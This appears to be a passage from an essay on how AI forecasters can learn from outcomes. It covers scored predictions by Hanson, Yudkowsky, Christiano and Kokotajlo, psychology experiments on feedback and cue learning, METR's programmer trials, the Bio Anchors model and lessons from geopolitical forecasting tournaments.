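Hanson's most obvious mistake involved Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts. He expected machines to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models could use ordinary writing first. He based his long timeline on researchers' estimates of how far their fields had moved towards human-level ability. One said 5% in twenty years, which at a steady pace implies four centuries. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind that researcher had worked on, and it got nine right.

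Yudkowsky's idea of a small team has also held up poorly. Christiano pointed out in the comments on *Beware boasting* that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts. A defender replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, an early language model, and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Christiano answered that neither model was close to taking over the world. Ten months later, another reader counted 290 listed contributors to GPT-4. Checkable numbers have rarely changed anyone's mind in arguments about these old debates, but the defender agreed that this one was evidence against the small-team view and reported having moved away from that view over the past year.

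The question of abruptness is still open, partly because of how Yudkowsky described the process. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded right only for the very end. He expected AI to take some number of years to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed nanotechnology. Garfinkel thinks this prediction will very probably fail, but it hasn't failed yet because it allows for an unspecified number of quieter years.

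Three of the five settled rows favour Yudkowsky and two favour Hanson, but the rows are not independent tests. Large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text turned out to work, which explains why AI is arriving before copies of brains, why general designs beat specialised ones, and why data, computing power and rich companies matter so much. Neither man described anything like this in 2008. We have therefore learned a lot about their claims, but much less about which of them to trust on a new question.

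### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give probabilities in their Olympiad bet, and AI's gold medal favours Yudkowsky's 16% over Christiano's 8% by two to one.

That ratio partly reflects how much work Christiano did on his estimate. He first put the chance below 4%. He then considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on ten past Olympiads, decided that gold seemed possible in two of them and "tough but possible" in four, and raised his estimate to 8%. Without that check, the result would have favoured Yudkowsky by four to one, although Christiano's general picture of AI would have been much the same.

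One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave 30%, and by the same arithmetic earned almost twice as much credit as Yudkowsky. When someone asked why the estimate was so high, the commenter said it was "just an intuition" that the task would be easier than most people thought. The intuition may have been good, but nobody else can learn much from it.

Christiano had also warned that a gold medal would depend heavily on which problems came up that year. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and said in advance that he would update less if an AI won gold without solving it. That happened in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than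 anything it had solved. The medals therefore revealed little new about AI's mathematical ability. Yudkowsky still deserves credit, since he was forecasting the medal and not what it would show about AI's ability, but Christiano has a good reason to give him less than the full two to one.

Christiano worked out what a larger set of bets could show, supposing he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%. If none of them happened, the odds would double in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would be ahead by about 1.6 to 1. Yudkowsky had complained about sceptics who keep saying that something won't happen in the next five years and are right until shortly before it does. Under this kind of scoring, these sceptics would gain a little credit for each correct "no" and could lose all of it with a single miss.

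### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published a scenario describing AI up to 2026. A reader who went back to it in 2025 found it surprisingly accurate. The reader gave it credit for anticipating:

- arguments about how shallow the models' understanding was
- models that reason at length
- elaborate systems built around language models
- heavy investment in apps that didn't quite work
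- a relative lull in 2024
- trouble with acting independently and producing new ideas
- alarming demonstrations that people dismissed

Someone who chose seven successes after the fact may have overlooked failures. Even if the list is fair, its value as evidence depends on how closely the items are related. Suppose Kokotajlo would have given each development an 80% chance and a well-informed outsider 40%. If the seven were independent, getting them all right would favour Kokotajlo over the outsider by 128 to 1. If they all followed from one idea, that language models would keep improving but remain unreliable for years, it would favour him by little more than 2 to 1. The real ratio must lie between these, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how he arrived at each detail.

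How much a few outcomes reveal about a forecaster also depends on who the forecaster is compared with. Kokotajlo recalls people at Anthropic and OpenAI telling him at the time that the scenario seemed about right. If his memory is accurate, he did much better than the public but perhaps not much better than other insiders. He thinks people make unusually good predictions by paying attention to the right things before others do, then extrapolating in a fairly basic way. That advantage should shrink as more people watch AI closely.

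In the 2022 discussion of *Beware boasting*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had little track record and that it was reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus instead of him or Yudkowsky. He also thought his forecasts about human-level AI were better than the typical Metaculus forecast. The 2021 scenario now gives him more of a track record, but it covers a period of fairly ordinary progress. He considers *AI 2027* harder to get right because much of it describes what happens after AI speeds up its own development.

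### Credit for a whole community

Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist, credits the whole community with one big success. In 2015 he attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He was dismayed that so many people there were discussing the dangers of AI, and wrote an article warning that the movement was being distracted from poverty and animal welfare. In 2026 he wrote that he had obviously been wrong and now has much more trust in the people who worried about AI.

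Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had believed, or less interested in trying. He also regrets having dismissed anything that sounded like futurism. He isn't a neutral judge, because he works for a foundation that has funded AI safety research.

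A single outcome can be strong evidence if people gave it very different probabilities beforehand. Suppose the worried people at the conference had given a 40% chance that AI would be one of the world's most important technologies by 2026, and Matthews had given it 4%. The outcome would favour them by ten to one, far more than the Olympiad bet favours Yudkowsky. These numbers are invented, but Matthews says he dismissed the idea, and several of the people he met built their careers on it.

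AI's rise can't show which of the worried people estimated the danger correctly. In 2022 Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, while Yudkowsky considered doom virtually certain. Both had taken AI seriously for years, so its rise gives Matthews about as much reason to trust one as the other. Matthews doesn't claim otherwise. He praises the community for being open to the possibility that AI would matter, and notes that its members have never agreed about the risks. His own view of predictions of 30% annual economic growth has moved only from outright dismissal to extreme scepticism.

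Some of his readers doubted that the community's remedies had worked. One, who had expected very little from AI, conceded that the community had been right about AI's progress but saw little evidence that safety researchers had changed its course. Companies have their own reasons to make reliable products, and films had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar decades earlier. Another reader suggested that early safety advocates might have started the race between AI companies sooner by helping to inspire some of the companies' founders. Supporters pointed to government safety institutes, independent testing groups and training programmes for researchers. Settling this would require an estimate of what would have happened without the community, and the fact that it correctly predicted AI would be important doesn't help with that.

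Successful predictions can also lead people to trust claims that nobody has tested. One reader argued that people should now give the same trust to researchers who think AI systems might be conscious. Those researchers may be right to take the possibility seriously, but the rise of AI is hardly evidence about whether it has experiences. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation often went badly wrong. Anyone deciding how far to trust a community with strange ideas should also count groups like the Extropians, which are easy to forget because their predictions failed.

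### Whom to defer to

Few people have time to evaluate every argument about AI, so most have to defer to someone. Garfinkel advised giving Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

One researcher strongly disagreed, arguing that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many people have clean records only because they never made a big claim. Someone who always reports the average of other people's opinions will also look well calibrated, but anyone who defers to that person is really deferring to the others. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and proposed correcting for that and then giving his general view of AI substantial weight.

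Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily have unusually reliable probabilities. Originality is a good reason to read someone's arguments, but the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

Another participant explained how much this can matter to a funder considering work to prevent pandemics that would cause human extinction. That work matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in half of futures if the chance is 50%. The first researcher thought that halving Yudkowsky's confidence in a claim would rarely change a decision about funding alignment research. This may be true within alignment, but it doesn't hold when funders compare alignment with other causes. Cutting the chance of doom from 90% to 45% raises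 the chance of survival from 10% to 55%, which makes the pandemic work more than five times as valuable.

There have been too few outcomes so far to settle whose probability the funder should use. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 95% and another at 10%. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of about 53%. If one of them had won a bet like the one on the Olympiad and received twice the other's weight, the estimate would be 67% if the first expert had won and 38% if the second had. Either estimate would still be far from the losing expert's.

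Garfinkel suggests relying on the average view of people who have studied the subject, while recognising that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. A funder who uses that average should probably lower the risk estimate somewhat, but the forecasters' records don't show by how much.

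## Experiments on learning from outcomes

Forecasters could each improve by learning from how their own predictions turn out, without first settling whom to trust. Psychologists have studied whether people learn this way since the 1950s, often using multiple-cue probability learning tasks, in which people learn to predict an outcome from several unreliable cues. The tasks are artificial, but the experimenter knows exactly how the cues relate to the outcome, and so can tell whether someone has learned that relationship or was just lucky.

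Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, describes an unusually large experiment with 972 students at Indiana University. On each of 300 trials, a student saw a square or a triangle made of either vertical or horizontal bars, and had three seconds to predict whether a left or a right arrow would follow. The correct arrow then appeared for two seconds next to the shape and the student's prediction.

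In one version of the task, the shape was useless, and a student who always followed the bars would have been right on about 82% of trials. Students who saw only the correct arrow after each prediction were right 61% of the time in the first hundred trials, 71% in the second and 74% in the third. In the other version, the shape carried some information too, but following the bars was still the best strategy and would have given the right answer 80% of the time. The students in this version improved from 64% to 71%.

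These students clearly learned from outcomes, but even after 300 trials they weren't doing as well as they could have. Most of them don't seem to have misunderstood the bars. In the last hundred trials of the first version, they followed the bars about 88% of the time, and ignoring the bars on the other 12% of trials is enough to explain the gap. (Since this is an average, it could also conceal a few students who never worked out what the bars meant.)

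### The lens model

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates not knowing the right rule from not sticking to it. Suppose a forecaster predicts how well each new AI system will do on a test, using its computing power, the amount of training data and the developer's previous score. A statistician can fit one formula that predicts the real scores from these three cues and another that predicts the forecaster's answers from the same cues. The forecaster's accuracy, r<sub>a</sub>, is the correlation between the forecasts and the real scores:

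r<sub>a</sub> = G·R<sub>e</sub>·R<sub>s</sub> + C·√(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)·√(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

- R<sub>e</sub> is predictability, the correlation between the first formula's results and the real scores.
- R<sub>s</sub> is consistency, the correlation between the second formula's results and the forecaster's answers.
- G is matching, the correlation between the results of the two formulas. It is 1 if the forecaster gives the cues the right relative weights.
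- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero if the forecaster has noticed something real that the formulas leave out, such as a fourth cue.

The square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained, so C matters little when both formulas fit well. The table starts with a forecaster with a predictability of 0.8, matching of 0.9, consistency of 0.7 and a C of zero, then changes one number at a time.

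| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Consistency rises to 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Matching rises to 1 | 0.56 |
| C rises to 0.3 | 0.63 |

This forecaster would gain about three times as much from being more consistent as from getting the weights exactly right, and could become more consistent without learning anything new about AI. If the forecaster raises every estimate after an impressive demonstration and lowers them all after a disappointing release, it may help to write down how much each cue should count and then calculate each estimate from those weights.

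*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments; the published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. On average, accuracy was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. If a formula had applied people's own weights with perfect consistency, average accuracy would have been 0.64. That figure may be optimistic because the formula wasn't tested on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses didn't correct properly for measurement error, so these averages are approximate.

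After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but didn't weight the cues better and weren't more accurate overall.

### Outcome feedback and task information

Castellan's students got outcome feedback, so they found out what happened but not why. Experimenters can also provide task information, which describes how each cue relates to the outcome. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises the early comparisons between the two.

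In 1965, F. J. Todd and Kenneth Hammond showed 72 students cards with a circle on them. The students had to estimate a number on the back from the size of the circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group saw the number after each guess. A second group instead received a comparison between how heavily they relied on each feature and how useful it was, and a third group received both. The comparison helped more than the numbers did, and adding the numbers to it didn't help further. In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane compared outcomes, task information and both with 30 students, and concluded that seeing the outcome after every trial made performance worse.

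Thirty students is a small sample, but outcomes could plausibly do harm. In the first version of Castellan's task, a student who followed the bars every time would still have been wrong on about 54 of the 300 trials. Each error looks like a reason to try something else, even though the student already has the best possible rule.

Todd and Hammond's comparison told students about both the task and their own judgments, so it doesn't show which part helped. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor suggested that it was the task information. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) tested this by having 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of several kinds of feedback, or none, and made the predictions again. Every group that received task information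 did better than the group that received no feedback. Students told only about their own judgments did no better than the no-feedback group, and adding this information to task information didn't help. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) found the same pattern with 323 students.

Castellan's results appear to contradict this. Castellan showed students the correct arrow every time and also gave most groups a message every ten or twenty trials. The messages reported how useful each cue had been, how heavily the students had relied on it, both, or the percentage of their answers that had been correct. None of the messages reliably raised the share of correct answers. In the second version of the task, one group that received both the usefulness of each cue and their reliance on it, based only on recent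 trials, finished at 66% correct, compared with 71% for students who saw only outcomes.

*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation. Its three experiments found that extra feedback can help in tasks with distinct categories, like Castellan's, if it helps people work out which way each cue points. People might learn from Castellan's messages that the bars had a weight of 0.6, but not whether vertical bars meant left or right. Similarly, someone who learns that regulation strongly affects how fast companies adopt AI still doesn't know whether a new law will speed up or slow adoption. Another problem was that weights based on only ten or twenty trials varied a lot by chance.

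Karelaia and Hogarth also compared people's accuracy at the beginning and end of the learning tasks. Some tasks used more than one kind of feedback, so they count in more than one row.

| Feedback | Tasks | Accuracy at the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Information about the person's own judgments | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

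People given outcome feedback improved less than people given none, but they started out more accurate and so had less room to improve. After adjusting for this and for other features of the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback helped. Task information improved people's matching and consistency, taken together, but its effect on accuracy was unclear. The evidence for task information is therefore fairly good, but weaker than the individual experiments suggest.

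People can sometimes learn a lot from outcomes alone. In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth describes, 57 people spent 200 trials learning to predict a number from three cues. Their answers had a correlation of 0.73 with the correct ones, and the best possible formula would have reached 0.83. They gave the cues weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, fairly close to the ideal 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. But Karelaia and Hogarth review earlier research that found outcome feedback helpful only when there were a couple of cues, and not in complex, uncertain tasks. Forecasting AI is usually a complex, uncertain task.

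Feedback can also do harm outside these prediction tasks. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 607 results, found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but that more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Feedback tended to be less effective when it drew attention to the person and away from the task. If that applies to forecasting, AI forecasters may learn less from being publicly ranked than from a list of the trends they misjudged.

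### Outcomes nobody sees

People in these experiments see the correct answer whatever they predict, but in ordinary life a person's judgment often determines which outcomes they see. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise their 1978 model of how this can lead people to trust poor judgment. An employer who rejects an applicant, for example, seldom finds out how well that person would have done the job.

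Suppose a funder who can't tell which research projects are promising chooses 20 out of 100. Half of the projects would succeed without a grant, and a grant raises the chance of success to 80%. About 16 of the 20 funded projects succeed, and the funder concludes that the choices were good. Checking the 80 rejected projects wouldn't correct the mistake, because only about 40 of them succeed, which seems to confirm that the funder chose well. The funder would have to fund some of the rejected projects to find out that they were just as good. Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could become and stay overconfident in this way under a wide range of conditions.

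They also describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. Better service improves tips, so his predictions keep coming true. He could test himself by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but that might cost him money, so he could reasonably decide not to. An AI company that withholds a model because it seems dangerous has a similar problem, and releasing the model to test that judgment could do much more harm than losing a tip.

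The waiter gets fast, frequent and perfectly accurate feedback, but he works in what Hogarth and colleagues later called a wicked learning environment. He gives good service to the customers he expects to tip well and bad service to the others. To learn whether he can predict tips, he would have to serve both groups equally well. That would make the environment kind, even if he only learned what they had tipped weeks later.

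Einhorn and Hogarth also summarise Berndt Brehmer's 1980 paper *In one word: Not from experience*, which points out that people outside the laboratory may not realise there is anything to learn. If they do, they may not know what it is, or be able to tell whether they have learned it. Castellan's students had a big advantage because the experimenter named both cues and said that they might help. Someone who follows AI news has to guess which of many details are cues. In another experiment by Castellan, which Holzworth summarises, 595 students did 400 trials each, and irrelevant cues hurt their performance less over time but never stopped hurting it.

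### The trial of AI coding tools

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools shows that people can misjudge an effect even while they experience it. Sixteen experienced programmers each worked on about fifteen real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took about 20% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

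The programmers knew how long each task had taken, but they did each one only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. METR could measure the difference because random assignment made the comparison fair. A forecaster who relied on these programmers' reports would have been wrong about whether AI sped them up at all, even though the programmers were skilled, had just used the tools and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

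METR then had trouble repeating the experiment. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but many more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those people probably gain the most from it, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. Becker and colleagues concluded that the new data didn't reliably show how much AI was helping.

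METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries a design in which nobody has to give up AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and because it only compares two models, it can't show how either compares with working without AI. But it suggests that a lesson from the 2025 trial, such as "AI slows down experienced programmers", could go out of date quickly.

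### Few outcomes and changing relations

Castellan's students saw 300 outcomes in about half an hour, and the learning tasks in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis averaged 103 trials. An AI forecaster might see a dozen outcomes in a year, several of which depend on the same new model. At that rate, a forecaster could take years to learn even the simplest things that participants learned in the laboratory.

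The outcomes are often unclear too, as with Cotra's question about whether AI had organised a child's birthday party. Holzworth summarises a 1973 study in which ambiguous feedback seemed to prevent people from changing their minds. In another 1973 study, errors in the feedback made people's judgments less accurate, mainly because people applied what they had learned less consistently.

The cues in AI forecasting also tend to move together. Suppose the computing power and the number of researchers behind AI both double every year. One forecaster thinks progress comes mainly from computing power, and another thinks it comes mainly from researchers. Their forecasts and scores will be the same until, say, a chip shortage stops the growth in computing power. Their forecasts will then differ, but their past scores won't help anyone decide which of them to believe.

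Karelaia and Hogarth found that people matched the right weights less well when the cues were related, but practice seemed to help most in tasks with closely related cues. In those tasks, a combined measure of matching and consistency was 0.83 when people had a chance to learn and 0.46 when they didn't. The two figures come from different tasks, with only about a dozen in each group. The difference may be large because people can rely on the wrong cue without much harm as long as it keeps moving with the right one.

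A cue's meaning can also change. In a 1965 experiment, 29 nurses predicted a number from three cues over 200 trials. At first, the first cue was the most useful and the third was worthless, but halfway through, the two swapped places. The nurses had the cues in the right order within the first 20 trials, but after the swap they didn't have the new order right until the third set of 20. *Learning in a changing environment* also found, in three experiments, that people adapted to both sudden and gradual changes. So people can cope with change if they see enough outcomes. At twelve independent outcomes a year, though, the nurses would have needed more than three years to adjust, and in AI the cues might have changed again by then.

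Forecasters can try to make up for scarce outcomes by learning from one another, but this can mislead them. Brehmer gave 54 pairs of students a prediction task in which each student could learn from both the outcomes and their partner. The students gave their partners too much weight and the outcomes too little. In a similar experiment with 48 pairs, students who had correctly relied on a single useful cue began using a worthless one after working with a partner who believed in it. AI forecasters often read each other's work, so they may be especially prone to these errors.

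An improvement after a bad year doesn't prove that a forecaster has learned anything. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people tend to seek help with their decisions when things are going badly, and things often get better afterwards anyway. If forecasters overhaul their methods only after their worst years, most of them will probably do better the next year even if the new methods are no better.

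### Tracing an error to its inputs

Nobody can give AI forecasters the kind of task information that students receive in these experiments, because nobody knows the true relation between, say, computing power and the arrival of human-level AI. The nearest substitute is to build a forecast from separate inputs and check each against measurements. If an input is wrong, forecasters can then see which assumption to change without waiting for the final outcome.

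*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* by Scott Alexander looks back on a well-known forecast of this kind, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. Her biological-anchors model, or Bio Anchors, used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how quickly developers were gaining access to more computing power and how quickly their algorithms were improving. She then calculated when these trends would close the gap between GPT-3 and AGI, with a central estimate around 2050.

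Alexander considers the model's premises impressively accurate but its conclusion about twenty years too late. AGI, by the usual definitions, hasn't arrived yet, so "too late" compares the 2020 forecast with what people expect now. Only some of the model's inputs can be scored, not its final answer.

As with the forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal, different mistakes can produce the same answer. The numbers in this table are invented, but the calculation works the same way as Cotra's.

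| Version | Operations needed for AGI | Growth in available computation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 10³⁵ | Tenfold every 3 years | 2056 |
| Same requirement, faster growth | 10³⁵ | Tenfold every 1.5 years | 2038 |
| Lower requirement, same growth | 10²⁹ | Tenfold every 3 years | 2038 |

The original forecast starts from 10²³ operations in 2020 and assumes AGI needs 10¹² times as many, which takes 36 years to reach at the forecast's growth rate. If AGI arrives in 2038, the forecast will have been 18 years too late, but the date alone would not be enough to tell whether the growth rate or the requirement was wrong. People can check the growth rate much sooner, because by 2025 available computation would have grown about 46-fold at the original rate and more than 2,000-fold at the faster one.

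Part of Cotra's real model soon failed a check like this. By 2022 there was evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition was halving about every nine months, faster than in the research Cotra had used. A forecaster could have corrected the halving rate immediately, without taking a view on when AGI would arrive.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* blames the estimate of how much computation AGI needs, arguing that this is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also notes that Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced its biological estimates with his own. This criticism may well be right, but it is harder to verify than the error in algorithmic progress, because nobody will know how much computation is enough until someone builds AGI.

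The two explanations also overlap, since better algorithms reduce the computation that AGI requires. People could describe the same unexpected improvement as either faster progress or a lower requirement. Cotra estimated the requirement for 2020 algorithms and treated later improvements separately. A reviewer who doesn't keep to that definition may count one surprise as two mistakes.

If the model's main error was its estimate of growth, forecasters can update that estimate with the new measurements and keep the rest of the model. If the main error was its estimate of the requirement, they should trust comparisons with the brain less, including in other forecasts that use them. Someone who knew only that the model's date was twenty years too late might move every AI forecast twenty years earlier, including forecasts about regulation or public opinion that never depended on either estimate.

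## What carries over from forecasting tournaments

Checking inputs helps people who forecast with a model, but most people forecast AI by judgment. The largest experiments on improving judgment took place in tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people predicted world events, and researchers randomly assigned some of them to get training or work in teams to see what made them more accurate.

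### What raised accuracy

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, set questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, experimented on its own forecasters.

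The project started with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. It randomly chose some of them for about 45 minutes of training in starting from how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. It also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of up to 25, whose members could share news and criticise each other's reasoning online. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2%, the first superforecasters, in five teams of twelve.

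The table shows second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 2, but the table uses 0 to 1, so the scores in the table are half of those they reported.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
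| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Working in teams helped forecasters more than training did, and the superforecasters did best by a wide margin. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their results should then have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that this didn't happen in either of the next two years. However, the superforecasters also got better teammates, so these results can't separate the benefit of being skilled from the benefit of working with skilled people.

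Superforecasters also revised their forecasts much more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams and 1.4 among people working alone. Many other participants seem to have made a forecast and forgotten about it. When people said they were 100% sure soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

The project repeated the training experiment for four years. Each year, among people who worked alone, those with training scored 6% to 12% better than those without. Experience helped less. People who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they could see their scores throughout.

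In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles from their training they had used for each forecast. Forecasts marked as comparing an event with similar past events tended to be more accurate, but those marked as using principles about how politics works did not. This may be because better forecasters made more of these comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised results.

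Good methods can still score badly on a single question. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such a death happened in a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

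### Bias, information and noise

A better Brier score doesn't show what improved. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the possible improvements with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in the table follow from that example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
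| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

Seeing the first toss gives a forecaster information. Misjudging the coin is a bias, because it pushes every forecast in the same direction. Reacting to an unrelated toss adds noise, which makes forecasts vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome. The informed forecaster says 0% and 50% as often as the noisy one does, so telling them apart requires the results of many rounds.

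Satopää and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each of these contributed to the Good Judgment Project's gains in accuracy 30 days before each question resolved. The percentages show how far each change lowered the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained people, working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
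| Trained teams and trained people working alone | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters and ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Reducing noise helped most in every comparison. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training mainly to remove biases. They estimate that eliminating all the noise would have cut the comparison groups' scores roughly in half, about twice the gain from eliminating bias.

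The result depends partly on how the model defines noise. Random errors push forecasts too close to 0% or 100%, so the model treats overconfidence as noise, though many psychologists would call it a bias. Training that makes people less overconfident is therefore measured as noise reduction. The analysis also covers only questions open for 180 days or less.

The findings about bias would have misled anyone who applied them directly to AI. About 19% of the tournament questions ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups gave change too much probability. Expecting less change in general would have improved these forecasts, but it would have worsened the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI progress, which were already too low.

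Reducing noise should help in both fields, because it doesn't require knowing which way people are wrong. The easiest method is to average several people's forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. Suppose 25 people forecast a benchmark score. They all share an error of 20 points, and each has a random error of about 20 points on top of that. A typical person will miss by about 28 points, and the average of their forecasts will still miss by about 20.

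### What to keep for AI forecasting

Forecasting AI differs from the intelligence tournaments in most of the ways that matter for learning.

| Condition | Intelligence tournaments | AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 100 to 150 a year | Perhaps a dozen outcomes a year |
| Time to an answer | 102 days on average in the first two years | Months for benchmarks, decades for long-run risks |
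| Similar past events | Usually available | Available for benchmark trends, disputed for AI that surpasses people |
| Links between questions | Weak, with subjects from bond yields to Ebola | Strong, since one new model can settle several |
| Scores | Regular, and visible during the year | Often late or missing |

Frequent updating should be the practice least affected by these differences. It takes little effort, and AI forecasters have repeatedly relied on starting figures that were already out of date. Averaging several people's forecasts should still help too, especially if they write down their own before seeing anyone else's.

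More complicated ways of combining forecasts are riskier. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm moved the average closer to 0% or 100%, which makes sense when people have separate evidence. If ten people each say 70% based on a different clue, the clues together may justify 95%. But AI forecasters often read the same announcements and blog posts, so ten answers of 70% may justify only 70%.

Starting from what happened in similar past cases (the base rate) works well for questions such as how fast a benchmark score will rise. It works less well for estimating the danger from AI, because people disagree about which cases are similar. In a 2023 project on AI risk, sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. People who were more worried started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Training both groups to use base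 rates can't resolve their disagreement about which one to use.

Teams are still worth trying, provided that their members learn to challenge each other as the project's teams did. Finding the best forecasters is much harder. The project had scores on 85 questions when it chose its first superforecasters, and a similar number of AI questions could take seven years to resolve at a dozen a year. Recruiting people who did well on geopolitics isn't a full substitute, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI's actual results less than half the probability that domain experts did.

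### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

It is unclear whether forecasters who do well over a few years are also right about the rest of the century. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The two may be unrelated, or the accuracy scores may have been too noisy to show a relation.

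Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

A measure's reliability is how closely its results would match if it were repeated. For accuracy scores, researchers can estimate it by splitting the questions into two sets and checking whether the same people do well on both. Suppose the true correlation between people's risk estimates and their accuracy is 0.4. If the risk estimates have a reliability of 0.8 but the accuracy scores only 0.1, the observed correlation will be 0.4 × √(0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.11.

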